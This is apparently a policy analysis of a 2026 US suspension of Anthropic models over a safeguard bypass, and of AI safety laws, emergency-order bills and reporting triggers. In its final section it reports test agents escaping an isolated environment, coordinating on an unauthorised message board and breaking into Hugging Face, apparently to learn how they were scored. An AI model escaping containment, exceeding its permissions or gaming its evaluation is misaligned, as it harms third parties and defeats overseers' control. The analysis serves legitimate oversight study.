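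The government could reply that a foreign company might train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation, so access might give away the technology after all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished software even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers a better argument, that export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers about cyber attacks. That would support a ban on the whole model only if its safeguards could not block those answers, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web (2026)), and Commerce lifted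 the controls a week later.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners. A developer able to verify nationality could have complied with the letter and kept serving every American user.

The procedure gave Anthropic little chance to reply. When the letter arrived, the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the bypass. Kessler said that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" he had applied and what would lead him to rescind the order (Representative Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

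Officials did suggest conditions for release, but informally and inconsistently. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote on X that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. Anthropic could patch one bypass in two weeks, but Fable would never have come back under the stricter condition.

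### The case for the order

The best argument for the government's action is that it was fast. The shutdown came about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, and an ordinary rule would have taken far longer. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks believed, a delay could have done permanent damage, because attackers keep the weaknesses they have found and the data they have stolen after a model goes offline. Commerce could reverse the suspension with another letter, since both models ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A much lower probability of harm is enough to justify a short suspension than a permanent ban.

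White House officials also say they tried persuasion first, and they called the controls a last resort (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic already knew about the bypass when officials asked it to act. On the officials' account, a company with a lot of money at stake had judged its own safeguards and decided to keep selling. An authority that could never overrule such a judgement would be little use, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute.

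The restriction ended within three weeks, and Anthropic published its changes and commitments. A new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would measure how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government could have used the same criteria to debate Amazon's finding on 12 June. The finding would apparently have scored low on the first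 criterion.

Some of the suspension's costs may outlast it. More than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to end it, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026)). In August five senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real, but warned that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if the government could cut off American ones without notice (Senator Gillibrand's office (2026)). That cost comes more from the order's unpredictability than from its length, so a published procedure could have reduced it without slowing the government much.

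The case for the suspension is also weaker because other models were available. If attackers could have done four-fifths of the damage with those models, the probability of harm needed to justify the suspension would have been five times as high.

### The order as an evidentiary threshold

Amazon had shown that a safeguard could fail, but there was no evidence of an injury, an attempted attack, or a user obtaining the skills that made Mythos dangerous. A law could reasonably let an authority act on a failed safeguard, but every leading model has safeguards that can be bypassed in some way, so that test alone would cover all of them. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The test may therefore have been a bypass combined with an underlying model at Mythos's level. That threshold is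 defensible, and Commerce could have answered much of the criticism by publishing it.

Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked, so its existence was hardly in doubt, but the evidence that it was serious was weak. The letter included no standard of proof for seriousness, but in practice "cannot be ruled out" seems to have been enough. Anthropic bore the burden of proof, because the models stayed off until it had satisfied Lutnick.

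The initial evidence came from Amazon, and a single cabinet secretary signed the order. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, but no independent body publicly checked its finding before the government acted. The administration was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and an outside review would have made it harder to dismiss the order as retaliation.

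The order lasted eighteen days but was not a true provisional measure, because it set no date for expiry or review. It ended when the two sides reached a deal, and could have lasted for years otherwise. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for showing it new models before release. That could encourage useful testing, but it also means an authority can obtain promises the law does not require by threatening to issue an order without court approval.

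Drug regulators acted on similarly thin evidence when they paused the Janssen vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting illness. Unlike Commerce, they had injuries to count, and they could describe each case without helping anyone cause another. But they also published the number of cases and their reasons immediately, and outside advisers weighed the deaths that resuming would prevent against those it would cause before voting on whether to resume. Commerce could have done some of this without revealing the method, by stating how serious the weaknesses were and whether other models could find them. Anthropic published much of that information on 30 June.

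*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) leaves open whether the order was wise, but argues that the improvised authority and lack of due process were a serious problem either way. That seems right. The government acted within a day and reversed itself within three weeks, but without rules that would make the next order predictable. A statute could add those rules and keep the speed, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are one proposal for doing so.

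### Whether the order averted anything

Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the suspension prevented an attack. It would help to know whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers had used the bypass before the shutdown. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched the first four days of use, before the shutdown. In its statements of 12 and 30 June, Anthropic did not report how many others had used the bypass.

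CAISI could also test the original safeguards against every bypass researchers have discovered since. If a bypass gave access to the capabilities that made Mythos dangerous, and an attacker could plausibly have found it in June, the order may have prevented harm. If none did, the order was more likely a false positive. The other five companies' warnings could also change that conclusion, because the public does not know whether those companies were repeating Amazon's finding or had found something worse.

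## What AI laws and bills require before an authority may act

The Commerce Department used an export law to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a statute for stopping a dangerous AI model. Several American states have since strengthened or prepared their own AI safety laws, and the European Commission gained enforcement powers in August. Members of Congress, Anthropic and campaigners have also proposed competing plans for a federal power to intervene.

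The rules contain two kinds of trigger. A reporting trigger requires a developer to tell an authority about an incident, and an action trigger lets the authority restrict a model. An authority needs both, because a broad power to act is of little use if officials learn about a problem months late.

### Laws in force or about to take effect

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first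 state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The state laws rely mainly on disclosure and outside checks. California can penalise developers for breaking their own published frameworks, but an inconclusive test a week before release would not let a state official delay the release.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, even if nobody has been hurt. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the article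 requires only that these harsher requests be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure, because EU measures must be proportionate.

This standard resembles the one in *Pfizer*, where the court accepted incomplete evidence but not conjecture. The inconclusive biology tests might meet it, particularly if the model had helped novices with most of the steps towards a weapon. But the Commission would struggle to use the power within a week, because it would normally have to evaluate the model first. The article also sets no expiry date for a restriction.

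### Most reporting duties begin after harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the criteria in such laws would catch the incidents that matter. It found that SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. All four EU categories of serious incident require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The clearest exception in SB 53 is for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

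A developer often sees a dangerous event but not its consequences. It might find in its logs that a model helped someone with a biological weapon, or that a thief copied the weights. Any attack would happen elsewhere, perhaps a year later, and the developer might never connect it to the earlier event. A duty that starts when harm occurs may therefore start without the developer knowing.

Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues propose the same rule for three kinds of AI incident: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They consider early reporting justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can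 see both the danger and the resulting harm. The second condition is hard to meet for biological weapons because nobody knows how likely the harm is. A fixed list avoids this problem because a developer can check whether an event is on it without estimating a probability.

The researchers tested their criteria on ten incidents. The criteria flagged five for international authorities, produced milder alerts for two, and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had classed as a near miss, so including a near-miss category in the criteria does not guarantee that they will catch near misses. A test on ten incidents also cannot show how many trivial reports such criteria would produce in a year.

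The size of the harm matters as well as its timing. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A hundred attacks that each did $20 million of damage would do $2 billion in total, but none would meet that definition. European rules for banks and other financial firms set much lower thresholds for computer failures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a loss of €100,000, and require firms to add together incidents that share a cause. Copying these thresholds for AI would be premature because banks have far more failures to learn from than AI developers do, but the rule on adding up related incidents would be easier to adopt.

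*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Developers know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, which government bodies can then check. Later laws can draw on what the state learns. This is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted from process rules. The Carnegie report also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The criteria above show why, since a law that collects reports of injuries will produce little evidence about near misses, which are most of what a regulator can hope to see before a catastrophe.

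### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed plan for acting earlier is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a compute threshold that several American laws share.

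The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has broader reporting triggers than SB 53. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if no one was harmed. The bill still leaves out cases where a user gets past a model's safeguards and obtains instructions for a weapon but does not use them, though a regulator would learn more about biological weapons from these cases than from any other near miss.

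The bill allows action when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

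The figure of 50 refers to the harm that the Secretary of Commerce fears, so nobody needs to have been harmed yet. The definition also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths could qualify if the Secretary and a judge considered it "material", but 40 injuries would be too few to qualify even if they were certain to happen.

"Imminent" is also weaker than it sounds, because the bill defines it as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk rather than the disaster. On a literal reading, a model that can already help a novice build a weapon creates a present risk, even if the novice would need a year to finish. A judge might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning of "about to happen", which would rule out most action on biological weapons. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the definition.

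The table follows an order from the first day.

| Stage | Who must show what | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Hearing at the Commerce Department | The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order | The developer applies within 10 days, and the Secretary decides within 30 days of that |
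| Final order | The Secretary makes a written finding, with facts and reasons | Lapses after 90 days |
| Renewal | The Secretary makes a new finding on the facts at that time | Up to 90 days each time, with no limit on the number |
| Court review | The developer argues that the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | The judge sets a timetable within 10 days |

Before making a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The Secretary would not need a technical assessment at this stage. The order would take effect when the developer received it, and would have to describe what created the risk, what the developer could do about it, if anything, and what would lead the Secretary to lift it. Members of Congress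 had asked Commerce for much of this information after the June suspension.

The Secretary could restrict part of a model's use, such as access by certain customers or any use without a particular safeguard. Under the cost-loss rule, a narrow order is worthwhile at a lower probability of harm than a complete shutdown would be. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model.

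If the developer requested a hearing, the government would bear the burden of proof. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", so it is unclear how much the government would have to prove. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is well short of "more likely than not". If judges adopted that meaning, the government could meet its burden fairly easily. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would conduct the hearing, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

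To continue past the provisional stage, the Secretary would need a finding that set out the facts and main reasons. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, it would have to apply them first. The Secretary could not repeat a provisional order on the same facts. These dates improve on the trade rule for provisional measures, which sets only "a reasonable period of time".

Developers could not ask a court to review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless they claimed that the law itself violated the Constitution. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, no judge would examine the evidence for it. An order as short as the June suspension, which lasted eighteen days, could therefore end without review. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would receive copies of both within three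 days.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court would ask whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This test is fairly deferential, much like the one in the dispute over leaded petrol, where judges looked for a rational basis. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Defying it could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison.

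The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Commerce Secretary could no longer use export law for that purpose. An official could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country, and a court might have to decide whether that was the real reason.

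In the opening example, a preliminary determination would probably be enough to stop the release temporarily, since testers could not rule out that the model would help novices. But 45 days is a short time to learn more. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for most of a summer, and its result was still ambiguous. If the evidence had not changed by the deadline, the Secretary would have to argue that a probability between 0.02 and 5 per cent was "material". The outcome would depend on how a hearing officer interpreted "material" and "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define.

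### Is the threshold too high?

One objection is that this kind of threshold suits dangers people have already seen. No AI system has caused 50 deaths in one incident, so an official would have to describe an unprecedented disaster and argue that the risk of it was already present. Officials would have the least evidence for the newest dangers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes a stronger version of this objection to a rival draft that would also require a judge's agreement before the government could block a model. The figures also exclude smaller but serious harms, such as a cyberattack that closed a hospital for a week, killed 20 people and cost $50 million.

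The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it invites arbitrary orders, and the June suspension is the obvious example. If the law required only a failed safeguard, an administration could suspend any leading model it chose, including one from a company it was in a dispute with over something else.

The main difficulty for a regulator is probably the lack of evidence about the probability and timing of the harm, rather than its size. The attacks that worry people most would kill far more than 50 people, so lowering the threshold to 10 would make little difference for biological weapons, though it would bring in more cyberattacks. A fixed standard for either probability or timing works badly because the probability that justifies action depends on the loss. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $200 million and would avert the whole loss. It is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is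 above 20 per cent when the possible loss is $1 billion, and above 0.2 per cent when it is $100 billion. The word "material" can cover both cases only if officials and judges accept a lower probability when the harm would be greater, as Judge Wright did with "endanger".

The bill already contains a rule of this kind for a different purpose, requiring the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both probability and magnitude. The emergency power does not require this comparison. An assessor could therefore conclude that a model was not worth its risks when the Secretary had no power to stop it, or the Secretary could suspend a model whose benefits outweighed its risks.

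Preventing arbitrary orders depends on procedure as much as evidence. An official who must publish the reasons for an order and defend them before a judge within two weeks has less room to abuse the power, even if the law requires little proof at first. The FRONTIER Act sets a fairly low initial standard and a firm time limit, but doesn't involve a judge until the second order. Allowing an early court hearing and publishing a redacted version of the provisional order would address much of the concern about arbitrary orders without raising the initial standard. These changes would slow the government only after the model was shut off.

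### Rival proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A test showing that a model might help a novice would probably not qualify, because the model would not yet have done anything.

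Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and to report incidents within 15 days. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If a company offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so it might not be covered when people know least about it, unless regulators count earlier versions as the same system.

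Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in October, and *Politico* published a leaked copy. The draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). These thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, points out that the draft contained no instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

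That omission would bias the cost-loss rule against acting, although a judge would no doubt consider the possible loss when deciding whether the risk was serious. Requiring a judge to rule before any order would also make a quick response harder. Anthropic had just been subject to an improvised order and had good reason to want protection from another, but a court could provide much of that protection by reviewing an order soon after it took effect.

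The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs called the wording on state law "not precise enough".

Anthropic's chief executive then took a different position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Government agencies or testers they license would have to examine frontier models. The government could block a model's release, or a company's internal training or use of it, if the model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". In *Anthropic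 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

"Unacceptable" is a more flexible test than "imminent" and would let officials weigh the probability of a harm against its size, but its effect would depend almost entirely on whoever defines it. Amodei's process could resemble the FRONTIER Act's or the leaked draft's, depending on how much proof it required and when a judge became involved.

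The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November that includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the power as targeted and subject to due process, but the sponsors are still seeking advice on the wording. "Immediate" could cause more problems than the FRONTIER Act's "imminent" if the final bill requires the harm itself to be immediate.

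The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group published on 4 December, would put more of the burden on developers by requiring independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed a covered system. It would also ban the most dangerous systems outright. An authority could keep an untested model off the market without first detecting an emergency. As with premarket approval, the weakness is that someone must decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

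| Rule or proposal | What someone must show | Who decides | What may follow | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and substantiated concern, for measures to reduce a risk | European Commission | Safeguards, restriction or recall, with no fixed end date | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension for 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Introduced in the House |
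| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act | Federal court | Block on a model | Under revision |
| Amodei's principles | Unacceptable risk to the public | Government, by a defined process | Block on release, training or internal use | Principles only |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Stop to a dangerous model | Outline only |
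| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent safety testing, before use | Independent testers | No use without testing, and some outright bans | Advocacy proposal |

California may add a shutdown power of its own. In a September order, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how the law could require a kill switch. The legislature can now consider their recommendations of 18 November, which cannot by themselves change the triggers in SB 53.

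The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also bar states from placing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this ban. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, but states could no longer try out better reporting triggers. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws offering more protection, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

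Both House bills will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Lieu wants the kill switch bill passed by then. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

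### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in an environment that was meant to be isolated. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, involved a model that the company had not released.

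SB 53 was in force, but it probably did not require a report. The attack did not cause a catastrophe as the law defines one, and loss of control counts only if harm follows. The deception trigger might have applied, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls and the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the company. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that escaping a container is not deceiving its owner, or that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the trigger did apply, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident. California had no power under SB 53 to order the tests to stop. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months later, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

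The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. New York's shorter deadline would have helped only if the incident counted as reportable.

In Europe, the duty to report would have depended on whether the break-in did serious harm, and the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. The Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg.

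Of the laws and bills, the FRONTIER Act would have done the most if it had been law and its reporting system had been running. The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that leave a test environment and attack another company have escaped their developer's control in any ordinary sense. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe it had happened, so by 24 July at the latest.

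An emergency order would have been possible but not certain. The bill covers a developer's internal use of a model, so it would have applied even though OpenAI had not released this one. The bill also lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one kind of incident. The Secretary would still have had to find a material risk that these agents would cause more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 casualties in a single incident. The break-in fell far below both thresholds, but hundreds of agents that had already attacked one company without permission might attack another where they could do more damage.

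If the Secretary had served a provisional order on 21 July, OpenAI would have had until 31 July to request a hearing and would have received a decision by 30 August. The order would have lapsed by 4 September unless a final order replaced it, and a final order issued on 3 September would have lasted until 2 December. The sensible order would have let OpenAI keep using the model but forbidden hacking tests until someone outside the company had checked the containment. Such an order would have burdened OpenAI little, so modest evidence would have justified it.

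The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would probably not have applied to the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties. Lawyers could argue that the attack was no longer part of a test once it reached Hugging Face, but the model was still unreleased.

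| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Could an authority have issued an order? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful, within 15 days if so | No |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Only if serious harm occurred and the research exemption did not apply | Not before 2 August |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Yes on a natural reading, within 72 hours | Possibly, from the day of the disclosure |
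| AI Kill Switch Act, if enacted | Probably not | Probably not |

The newer proposals are harder to apply because they do not define key terms. Anthropic's leaked draft covers containment failures, but blocking the model would still have required a judge to find an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Amodei's principles would let the government stop internal use of a model and would require developers to disclose "serious incidents". The Future of Life Institute would require tests before anyone used a system, but in this case the danger came from the test itself, so a law that requires more testing also needs rules on how developers contain systems during tests.

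A reason to exempt tests from reporting is that developers should try to make their models misbehave in the laboratory, and they may test less thoroughly if every bad result goes to a regulator. That reason no longer applies once an agent reaches somebody else's computer. Congress could keep the exemption for what happens inside a test and require a report as soon as a model gets outside it.
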